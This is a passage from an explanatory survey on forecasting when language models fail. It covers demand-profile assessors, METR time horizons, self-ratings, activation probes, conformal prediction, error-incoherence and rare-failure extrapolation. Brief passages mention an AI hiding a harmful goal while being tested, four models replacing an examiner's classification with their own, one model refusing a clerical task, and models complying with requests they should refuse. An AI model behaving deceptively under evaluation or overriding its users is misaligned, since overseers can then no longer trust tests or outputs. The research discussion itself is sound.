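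A simple prediction compares the model's ability profile with the question's demand profile. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the question is well within the model's reach on three scales but two levels above its ability on the second. The prediction is failure, and the likely reason is the shortfall on that scale. In a real case, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, so the model should usually succeed, and it answered 90.5% of the benchmark correctly. Questions from the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model answered 13.3% of them correctly.

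That score is plausible even though the demands are close to the model's abilities. An ability of 4.3 means only slightly better than even odds at level 4, and an olympiad problem combines several such demands. If a problem required three steps and each had an independent 55% chance of success, the model would solve it about 17% of the time. The profiles also explain why the model scored only 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions. These questions demand less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems, but they also require a lot of knowledge of the natural and applied sciences.

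To make numerical forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each language model. A random forest averages the outputs of decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the data. Theirs used only the 19 numbers for each question and took about four seconds to train on a laptop processor. They compared it with two assessors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that used an average of numerical codes for the words. The other was a language model with 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuning it to predict success took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. An earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), gives the full results. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight given to more accurate models. Each cell gives the AUROC and then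 the calibration error.

| Questions used for the test | Demand levels | Word codes | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.04 |
| From unseen tasks | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.79, 0.08 |
| From unseen benchmarks | 0.75, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.11 | 0.69, 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model did, though their probabilities were more accurate. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. On unseen benchmarks, the word codes did slightly worse than chance on average, so any links they had learned between vocabulary and difficulty did not carry over. For GPT-4o their AUROC was 0.40, which means they tended to rank its failures above its successes.

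GPT-4o was the most predictable model on familiar tasks, with forecasts based on the demand levels reaching an AUROC of 0.882. AUROC differs from the share of forecasts that are right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5. Zhou and colleagues found similar predictive power when a DeepSeek model rated the questions instead of GPT-4o, which suggests that GPT-4o was not predictable just because it had rated them itself.

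A more serious reservation is the choice of questions. The study included only tasks with an objectively right answer, and it excluded instances that looked ambiguous or wrongly labelled and those on which two automatic graders disagreed. This and other cleaning reduced the collection from 21,996 to 16,108 instances. The reported accuracy therefore applies to questions that have a good test oracle. Marketing speeches and most other work without a specification would not have qualified. The newest models in the study also date from January 2025, and few of the questions were hard enough to challenge the strongest models even then.

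### Task length as a predictor

A much simpler forecast needs only one feature, the time that a skilled person would take over the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives the formula, which one can rewrite as

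p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. These two points imply a β of about 0.8. The curve gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of success on a five-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one. Because the chance falls gradually, no single task length separates reliable success from near-certain failure. The curve reaches 99% at tasks of about half a minute, but it was fitted to much longer tasks and may not hold there.

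Time horizons have grown quickly since then. METR's original chart showed them doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that progress was still fast and getting harder to measure. A forecast based on last year's horizon is therefore out of date.

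Task length can track AI progress well without predicting single cases well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analyses METR's public data on 228 software tasks. It fits a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI, with a standard deviation for the scatter of tasks around the curve. Two tasks that take people equally long can therefore differ in how hard they are for a model, and a forecast from length alone misses that difference. The human times are also uncertain, because METR averages the successful attempts and some tasks had few or none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either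 direction. In the GPT-5 example, a horizon 2.3 times shorter would reduce the forecast success rate for a one-hour task from 66% to 50%.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they rest on extrapolations from other benchmark scores, but even an error a tenth as large would matter when planning a project.

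The curve fits worst for work without a checkable answer. The time a person needs for such work is a poor guide to whether a model will do it well, even when that time is easy to estimate. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Asking the model

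Developers can also prompt a language model to state how confident it is in its answer. This requires no training data or access to the model's internal workings. Studies usually find that stated confidence is too high. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether other questions would work better. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight areas, ranging from coding and physics to recognising emotions. After each answer, they asked the model for ratings from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task had taken, its ability to do the task, and more emotional matters such as how pleasant the task was. The researchers treated the ratings only as signals that might accompany errors, and took no position on whether a model examines itself.

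For most models, effort or ability ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence ratings did. On the harder tasks, the AUROC of the best single rating was 6.7 percentage points higher than that of confidence for proprietary models and 8.9 points higher for open ones. Choosing the best of seven ratings for each model after seeing the results probably exaggerates the gain, but effort and ability were repeatedly the best, and the emotional ratings added little. When converted into estimates of success, effort ratings were also the least over-optimistic of the three.

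Averaging all seven ratings gave worse predictions than confidence alone. A classifier trained on the ratings did better, raising the AUROC on hard tasks by about 0.11 for proprietary models and 0.17 for open ones. This classifier is an assessor with ratings as its features, so it again needs a set of questions with known answers.

Whichever rating the researchers used, errors were easier to predict when a task involved recalling facts than when it required several steps of reasoning. They were also easier to predict when a task had one objective answer than when it called for judgement. The finding about judgement is discouraging for systems without a specification, but hardly surprising, since the people who mark such answers can disagree.

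Ratings made after the answer come too late to avoid running the model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore also asked some of the models to reflect beforehand and let them decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% of the hard questions right when it had to answer them all. When prompted to consider confidence, effort and ability first, it got 41.5% of the questions it chose to answer right. DeepSeek V3.2 improved from 38.2% to 53.4%, but Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%. Gemini's advance ratings helped predict which questions it would fail, but its decisions to decline hardly reflected them. A developer could get better results from such a model by using its ratings to decide separately which questions it should answer.

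It is unclear what the ratings measure. A model might detect something about its own attempt, or it might have learned from its training data which kinds of questions people find hard. The ratings kept most of their predictive value after the researchers controlled for an outside estimate of each task's difficulty, and larger models gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks. Both results suggest that the ratings depend on the model as well as the question, but neither is conclusive.

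### Warnings during a run

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. As it writes, it computes many internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that converts a weighted sum of these activations into a probability, such as the probability that the answer is going wrong. Because a probe works at every token, it could in principle stop a bad answer before the model finishes writing it.

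Whether probes give early warning depends on when they raise the alarm, which the usual measures don't capture. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied a failure with a clear starting point, in which the model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Apertus, Llama and Mistral). Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked the marks in the test data. The researchers then set each probe's alarm threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate validation set would trigger it.

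For comparison, the researchers tested a rule that raises an alarm only when a response hits the length limit. Every loop in the study ends there and few healthy responses do, so the rule had an AUROC of 0.999 on all three models. But it is useless as a warning, because the alarm comes only when the model has already produced all the repetition it can. On Apertus, that was typically 3,276 tokens after the loop had begun. The probes had almost the same AUROC, but on Apertus 66% of the simplest probe's first alarms came before the loop, compared with 25% for alarms placed at random, and the median lead was 172 tokens. On Llama, 59% came before the loop, compared with 34% at random, and the median lead was 137 tokens. On Mistral, only 26% came early, and the median alarm was 108 tokens late. The researchers suspect that Mistral's activations may contain little or no sign of a loop until it starts.

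Even the successful probes would be awkward to use. In the Apertus test set, 116 of the 3,650 responses went into loops. The probe caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged 5.6% of the other responses, or roughly 200, so false alarms outnumbered real ones. Even a low false-alarm rate can have this result when failures are rare. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of an alarm, which are minor if the system merely generates the response again.

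The probes also gave much less early warning on prompts from sources held out of training. They still caught nearly every loop on Llama and Mistral, but the share of early alarms fell to 20% and 12%. Failures other than loops can be harder to predict early because, unlike a repeated phrase, they may have no identifiable first token. For example, a translation that gradually shifts the meaning of a contract may not go wrong at any single point. De Negri and colleagues leave these other kinds of failure to future work.

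### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Unlike these predictors, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee about how often it will be wrong. The method, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, produces sets of answers.

Suppose an image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and its developers want a set of labels for each image that contains the right one 90% of the time. They collect 99 images with known labels. For each image they calculate a score, 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label, so worse predictions get higher scores. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.7. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score is at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

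To see why this works, add the new image's score to the other 99. If the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The set misses the right label only if the new score ranks among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10%. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

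The argument doesn't assume that the classifier is accurate or that its probabilities are calibrated. A poor classifier produces larger sets. The size of the set therefore tells us something about the instance. A single label suggests that an image is easy, whereas a person should probably check an image with six.

However, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 80% of images are easy and the sets contain the right label for 98% of them, but for only 58% of the remaining 20%, which are hard. The overall figure is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 90%, as promised, but a user with a hard image has much less protection than that. Developers can calibrate separately for each group if they know the groups in advance and have enough labelled examples of each. Open-ended text is harder still because nobody can list, for example, every acceptable translation of a sentence. Developers have to work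 with a sample of candidate answers instead, and need an oracle to decide which are acceptable.

Exchangeability is also a strong condition. It holds if the developers draw the 99 images and the new one at random from the same source. It can fail if they calibrate a translation model on news articles and then use it on contracts, or if a model's settings change between calibration and use, as in the audit described earlier.

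### Forecasts for unfamiliar cases

An assessor offers no such guarantee, but its forecasts get worse for the same reason. ADeLe's AUROC, for example, fell from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.75 on unseen benchmarks. Suppose that the law firm's assessor gives good and bad translations scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the firm accepts checking 20% of the good translations unnecessarily. The firm would catch about 71% of the bad translations with an AUROC of 0.84, but about 54% with 0.75, and the rest would reach the client unchecked.

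Individual models also differed from this average. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Even so, o1's calibration error on the unseen benchmarks was below 0.02. Someone could therefore have used these forecasts with some confidence to estimate roughly how many of a thousand new questions o1 would get wrong, but they would have been much less useful for identifying which ones.

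Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the training data. Their 63 tasks cover only some combinations of demands and include too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail. They expect forecasts for new benchmarks to become as good as those for familiar ones if the training questions cover more of these combinations, but they have not tested this. An assessor can learn little about failure from a model that rarely fails, and questions that the latest models get wrong can be hard to find. METR (2026) noted in January that even its updated collection had relatively few tasks that these models could not do.

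For now, users can best protect themselves by testing the assessor on their own material. The law firm could have a bilingual lawyer grade a few hundred of its past translations and check whether the bad ones are those with low forecasts. It could also compare the demand levels of each new contract with those in the assessor's training data. If a contract requires far more legal knowledge than anything in that data, the forecast is an extrapolation, and the firm should send the contract to a lawyer even if the predicted chance of success is high.

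## Do errors become easier to predict as models improve?

Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183 so regularly that their errors were easy to predict, and nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people began to rely on them and were surprised when the models got an easy sum wrong.

How predictable a model's errors are depends partly on how often it succeeds. A forecaster who knows only the model's success rate, p, can achieve an average Brier loss no lower than p × (1 − p). That minimum is about 0.05 for a model that succeeds 5% of the time, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.05 again at 95%. As a model improves, its individual outcomes therefore become harder to forecast until it succeeds half the time, and easier after that, unless the forecaster can tell which cases will fail.

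### Errors on easy questions

People might still rely on a model that often fails if it never failed on easy questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether newer models met that condition. They compared 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LaMA models and twelve of the BigScience project's BLOOM models. The strongest was GPT-4. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Developers had "shaped up" the others with further training, for example to follow instructions or to give answers that people preferred.

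The five sets of questions involved adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another city, answering multiple-choice science questions, and reworking information, such as listing a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. Each set had 15 phrasings, drawn from or inspired by sources such as textbooks and exams. The models produced about 4.2 million answers, which simple scoring rules classified as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal, an evasion or text that didn't address the question.

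Zhou and colleagues also needed a measure of how hard each question looks to people. In the first of two human studies, participants tried some of the questions and reported how hard they expected them to be. The researchers used the results to choose a measurable stand-in for difficulty for most of the question sets, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then converted each measure to a score from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of people whom participants would expect to fail the question. The sum 24427 + 7120 scores 35 and the anagram "ngiotuq" scores 50.

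How difficult humans find a question predicted the models' errors well. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose in every set, and the correlation was high except for the BLOOM models on addition. But the models were unreliable even on easy questions, except for GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right in any set, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

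A high correlation between difficulty and errors doesn't guarantee a safe range. Suppose accuracy falls steadily from 85% on the easiest questions to 5% on the hardest. Difficulty then predicts well which questions are riskier, but someone who asks only the easiest ones will still get a wrong answer about one time in seven. An operating envelope requires a sharper drop, with almost no errors below some level of difficulty. The shaped-up models did worse than the raw ones on Zhou and colleagues' measure of how closely success matches this pattern.

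The newer models also gave wrong answers where older ones had given no answer. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models had a raw and a shaped-up version with the same original training, and the shaped-up versions avoided far fewer questions but gave many more wrong answers. One likely reason is that developers had penalised hedging. Most of the older models' avoidant answers were unintelligible as answers rather than cautious, but users could see at once that the model had failed. In both generations, avoidance rarely rose faster with difficulty than wrong answers did, so it did not single out the hard questions.

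Rewording the question did not reliably reduce errors. The shaped-up models were less sensitive to phrasing, but some phrasings that helped with hard questions caused more errors on easy ones.

In the second human study, participants judged whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. An imperfect model would still be safe to use on questions people found easy if they caught its errors there. This held only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On other questions, participants often accepted wrong answers, and they did not become noticeably more suspicious as the questions got harder.

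Most participants were not experts, so the study may understate how well an expert, such as a chemist checking chemistry answers, would do. It also had no data on how often people use each phrasing, and it left out models that use external tools or reason at length before answering. A model that uses a calculator can avoid most of the addition errors.

Research suggests that later models make fewer errors on easy questions but still make some. In the ADeLe study, a DeepSeek model from January 2025 got nearly a tenth of school mathematics questions wrong, although they were well within its abilities. Some newer models can also decline questions selectively when prompted to, as the experiments with Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed.

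Missing answers have not disappeared either, though the causes can be different. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models with extended reasoning switched off and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. On a set of mathematics problems, 49 of 450 Qwen answers reached the limit before giving a result, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek. None of the 750 answers to multiple-choice science questions did. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, all five DeepSeek cases produced an answer, three right and two wrong. A user who knows the limit and the type of task can therefore predict this kind of failure fairly well and often prevent it.

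Accuracy was harder to compare because the ranking changed with the scoring method. Automatic scoring put DeepSeek 7.9 percentage points behind Qwen on the mathematics problems. After three other language models rechecked answers that the scorer might have rejected by mistake, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. The recheck covered a larger share of DeepSeek's rejected answers, which may explain part of the reversal.

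### Consistent and inconsistent errors

All the runs in the 2024 study used settings that make a model's output nearly the same each time. Most people use models with some randomness in the choice of words, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. How well a model's errors can be predicted depends partly on how much its answers vary.

Take a question with two options and let p be the share of runs in which the model picks the wrong one. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the average error is p, and it splits into two parts:

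error = bias² + variance

p = p² + p(1 − p)

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much answers from single runs vary around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error, so it is 0 if every error is consistent and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from variance.

Suppose two models are both wrong 30% of the time. The steady model fails the same 30% of questions on every run and gets the rest right. The erratic model has a 30% chance of failing any question on any run.

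| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.7 |
| Error after a majority vote of five runs | 0.30 | 0.16 |

For the last row, a vote of five independent runs goes wrong if at least three of them are wrong. For the erratic model, the probability of this is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163.

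With fifteen runs, the error rate falls to 5%. Voting doesn't change the steady model's error rate, because its runs all agree. Voting can also increase errors. If a model fails a question in 70% of runs, a majority vote of five runs will be wrong about 84% of the time.

Anyone who has checked the steady model's answer to a question once knows how it will do on that question next time, and if its failures have something in common, an assessor can learn to forecast them on new questions. No assessor can predict which of the erratic model's answers will fail, because its failures come from chance, like the tosses of the biased coin in the earlier example. The lowest possible Brier loss for the erratic model is again 0.21, which equals the variance.

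But the erratic model's error rate is easier to predict. It stays at 30% whatever mixture of questions people ask, while the steady model's rate depends on the mixture.

Running the erratic model twice also gives some warning of its errors. The two runs disagree 42% of the time, and when they agree, the answer is wrong only about 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single run. The steady model's runs always agree, so repeating them doesn't help the user predict its errors.

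### Longer reasoning and larger models

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured where they fall. The work was part of a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. In most experiments, they ran each question at least 30 times, changing the random seed that governs the choice of words. For two multiple-choice benchmarks, they also varied the sample questions in the prompt. They kept the model itself fixed, whereas researchers in the earlier experiments on underspecification retrained models with new seeds.

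The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They answered science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions on matters such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, trying to fix reported software faults, and automatic tests checked the results. For multiple-choice questions, the main analysis replaced squared error with a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Squared error gave similar results.

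In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions usually take more reasoning, so to control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs of each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent. This is possible with four answer options because wrong answers can be spread over three of them instead of concentrated on one.

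Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A run that is unusually long for its question may therefore be more a sign of difficulty than a cause of inconsistency.

Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent errors were. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their errors became more consistent with size on the easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small models learned to imitate a step-by-step procedure for minimizing a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

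To reduce the inconsistency, the researchers also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging five runs of the erratic model above would cut its variance from 0.21 to 0.042 and leave its squared bias at 0.09. Averaging works for questions, which a user can ask again, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't start over. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. They infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

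### Objections to the measure

The paper drew criticism within days on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's original term, "incoherence", suggests an agent whose actions serve no purpose, while the measure only compares two parts of the error, variance and bias. A model that is almost always right scores close to 1 if its variance is tiny and its bias is even smaller, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0.

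In the two-option example, a model that fails at the same rate p on every question has an error-incoherence of 1 − p. If training halves the erratic model's error from 30% to 15%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.70 to 0.85, even though it now gives the same answer more often. So a rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic. One of the paper's authors replied under the post that the word had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

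RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's summary chart show inconsistency rising with intelligence. But one of those is the artificial task, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, AI models, organisations and well-known humans by their impressions. The third setting, which measured ordinary language models, gave the mixed result. Sohl-Dickstein himself calls the effect of size complex and the effect of task length "extremely robust", which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

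RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagreed most about deception. RobertM worries about an AI system that hides a harmful goal and behaves well while people are testing it. The few errors it made during testing might well be inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is true of failures that occur during the test, but this system would wait until the test was over, so low bias on a test is weak evidence against this kind of deception.

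*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning goes with less consistent answers, but suggests that the questions could explain the correlation. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can be found for almost any of them. Answers from longer runs would then vary more, whichever model produced them. Comparing long and short runs of the same question does not rule this out. The objection matters less for predicting errors than for explaining the inconsistency or projecting it to future models, because an unusually long run is still a reason to ask the question again and compare the answers.

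Inconsistent errors may also have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) lists an agent that loses track of an instruction it read much earlier, one that never looks for the information it needs, and one that has the information but weighs it badly. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the critical decision. If the failure goes away, the agent had lost track of the instruction. If it persists, the next step is to offer the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information. The author predicts that lost instructions explain most of the inconsistency in long runs, but had not yet run the test. The results would help engineers choose a remedy, which depends on the kind of failure.

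Hägele and colleagues point out the limit that matters most for systems without a specification, which is that bias is defined only relative to a right answer. Variance can be estimated without one, by running a system many times and comparing the outputs. When the researchers let models answer the safety questions in their own words, they could therefore measure how much the answers differed but not how wrong they were. A translation service that mistranslates a legal term in the same way every time would look reliable on such a test.

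### Repeated runs of one task

Newer models can still differ greatly from one run to the next. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same clerical task three times each in May and June 2026, using the models' ordinary web pages. Each model had to read a 60-question medical exam and fill in eight fields for every question, such as its chapter and difficulty. The median model got all eight fields right for 99.2% of questions when only completed work was counted, but the median fell to 66.7% when missing work was counted as wrong.

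The gap came mostly from runs that failed completely. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were each perfect in two runs and delivered nothing in the third. Based on those runs, someone who tried either model once would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing a perfect result. Gemini 3.5 Flash was perfect once and refused the task twice. Some failures came from the web platform rather than the model, as when Kimi was cut off after too many tool calls. The examiner doesn't get the table either way, but a forecast based on the model alone would miss the platform failures.

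Other models failed in the same way every time. GPT-5.5 finished all three runs but got only 25.6% of questions fully right, mainly because it shortened one of the fields. Qwen 3.7 completed only five or six questions in each run. These failures are predictable, and better instructions might partly correct them.

On one question, four models independently replaced the examiner's classification with their own. A user who compared several models might have taken their agreement as confirmation that the answer was right. Combining systems removes only the errors they do not share, so this is the steady model's problem on a larger scale.

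Three runs per model is a very small sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors in its three runs, but by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, that only rules out a failure rate above about 63%, with 95% confidence. The study is better evidence that single runs can mislead than of how reliable each model is.

### Uneven success across tasks

A model can be reliable at one job and unreliable at another that looks no harder. The most recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the agents the company's own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

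These improvements made individual outcomes harder to forecast. Someone who knew only the average for two-to-four-hour tasks would have had a Brier loss of 0.18 in March and 0.25 in October. Using the March average in October would have raised the October loss to about 0.30. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the work they gave to agents, so the agents themselves may have improved by more or less than the measured amount. This gives forecasters a second reason to keep their figures up to date, because people hand over different tasks as they learn what a system can do.

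Errors are much easier to predict when the forecaster knows the type of task. Between August and mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for watching over training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If a team delegates equal numbers of both, the overall success rate is 52%, and a forecaster who knows only that rate has a loss of 0.25. Knowing each task's type, and nothing else about it, reduces the loss to 0.18.

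An agent's average success rate also doesn't determine how consistent it is. Suppose a team runs the same job on three nights with an agent that succeeds at 46% of such jobs. If the agent behaves like the erratic model, all three runs will succeed only about 10% of the time, whereas if it behaves like the steady model, they will either all succeed or all fail. With the steady model, the team will therefore know after the first night how the other two will go.

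## Can small tests forecast rare failures?

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions a day. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 passes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a fault that one prompt in a hundred million triggers. Even a test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but a deployment of ten billion would trigger it about a hundred times.

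Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more data than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million samples. A small test can therefore provide information about rare failures only if each query yields more than a pass or a fail.

### How close a query comes to failing

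In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found a way to get that information. Replies to the same query can differ, so they measured each query's elicitation probability, p, the probability that a single reply to it shows a particular behaviour.

A customer-service chatbot might occasionally answer an English question in French. A tester who asks it 1,000 questions once each may see no French answers. The test would then give the same result for a question with a one-in-a-million chance of a French answer and a question with a one-in-ten-thousand chance, although the chatbot is 100 times as likely to fail on the second.

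Small probabilities of failure are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 requests that they should refuse. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

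Running every query thousands of times takes a lot of compute. If the behaviour consists of one particular sentence, we can calculate p without generating any replies. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and p is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in the sentence, given the query and the tokens before it. Jones and colleagues used this method in most of their experiments.

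### Extending a line beyond the data

Let Q(n) be the value of p that one query in n reaches or exceeds. This is roughly the highest p that one should expect among n queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for Q(1,000), and the aim is to forecast Q(100,000) or more. Jones and colleagues first convert each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Since p is between 0 and 1, −ln p is a positive number that shrinks as p grows. Taking the logarithm again and reversing the sign gives a score that rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.

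Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the Gumbel type. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n exceeds the score they want to forecast, so S(ψ) = 1/n there, and

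−ln n = aψ + b, so ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The preprint reverses the sign of b; Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version.) Converting the score back to a probability gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the top 1% of questions to the chatbot have a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The two scores are −2.63 and −2.22. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten, which gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52. For 10,000 questions, ln n is 9.21, so ψ ≈ −1.81 and p ≈ 0.2%.

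On a straight line, each tenfold rise in n divides −ln p by the same number, here 13.8/9.2 = 1.5. Using this ratio gives the same forecast with less arithmetic.

| Number of questions, n | −ln p | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A tester who had never seen the chatbot answer in French could therefore forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 questions would get a French answer about once in 60 tries.

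Jones and colleagues call this highest p the worst-query risk. They use the same line to forecast how many queries will have a p above a chosen value, and the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. That chance can be high even if every query has a low p. If each of 100,000 questions has a p of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one French answer is about 63%.

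### How accurate the forecasts were

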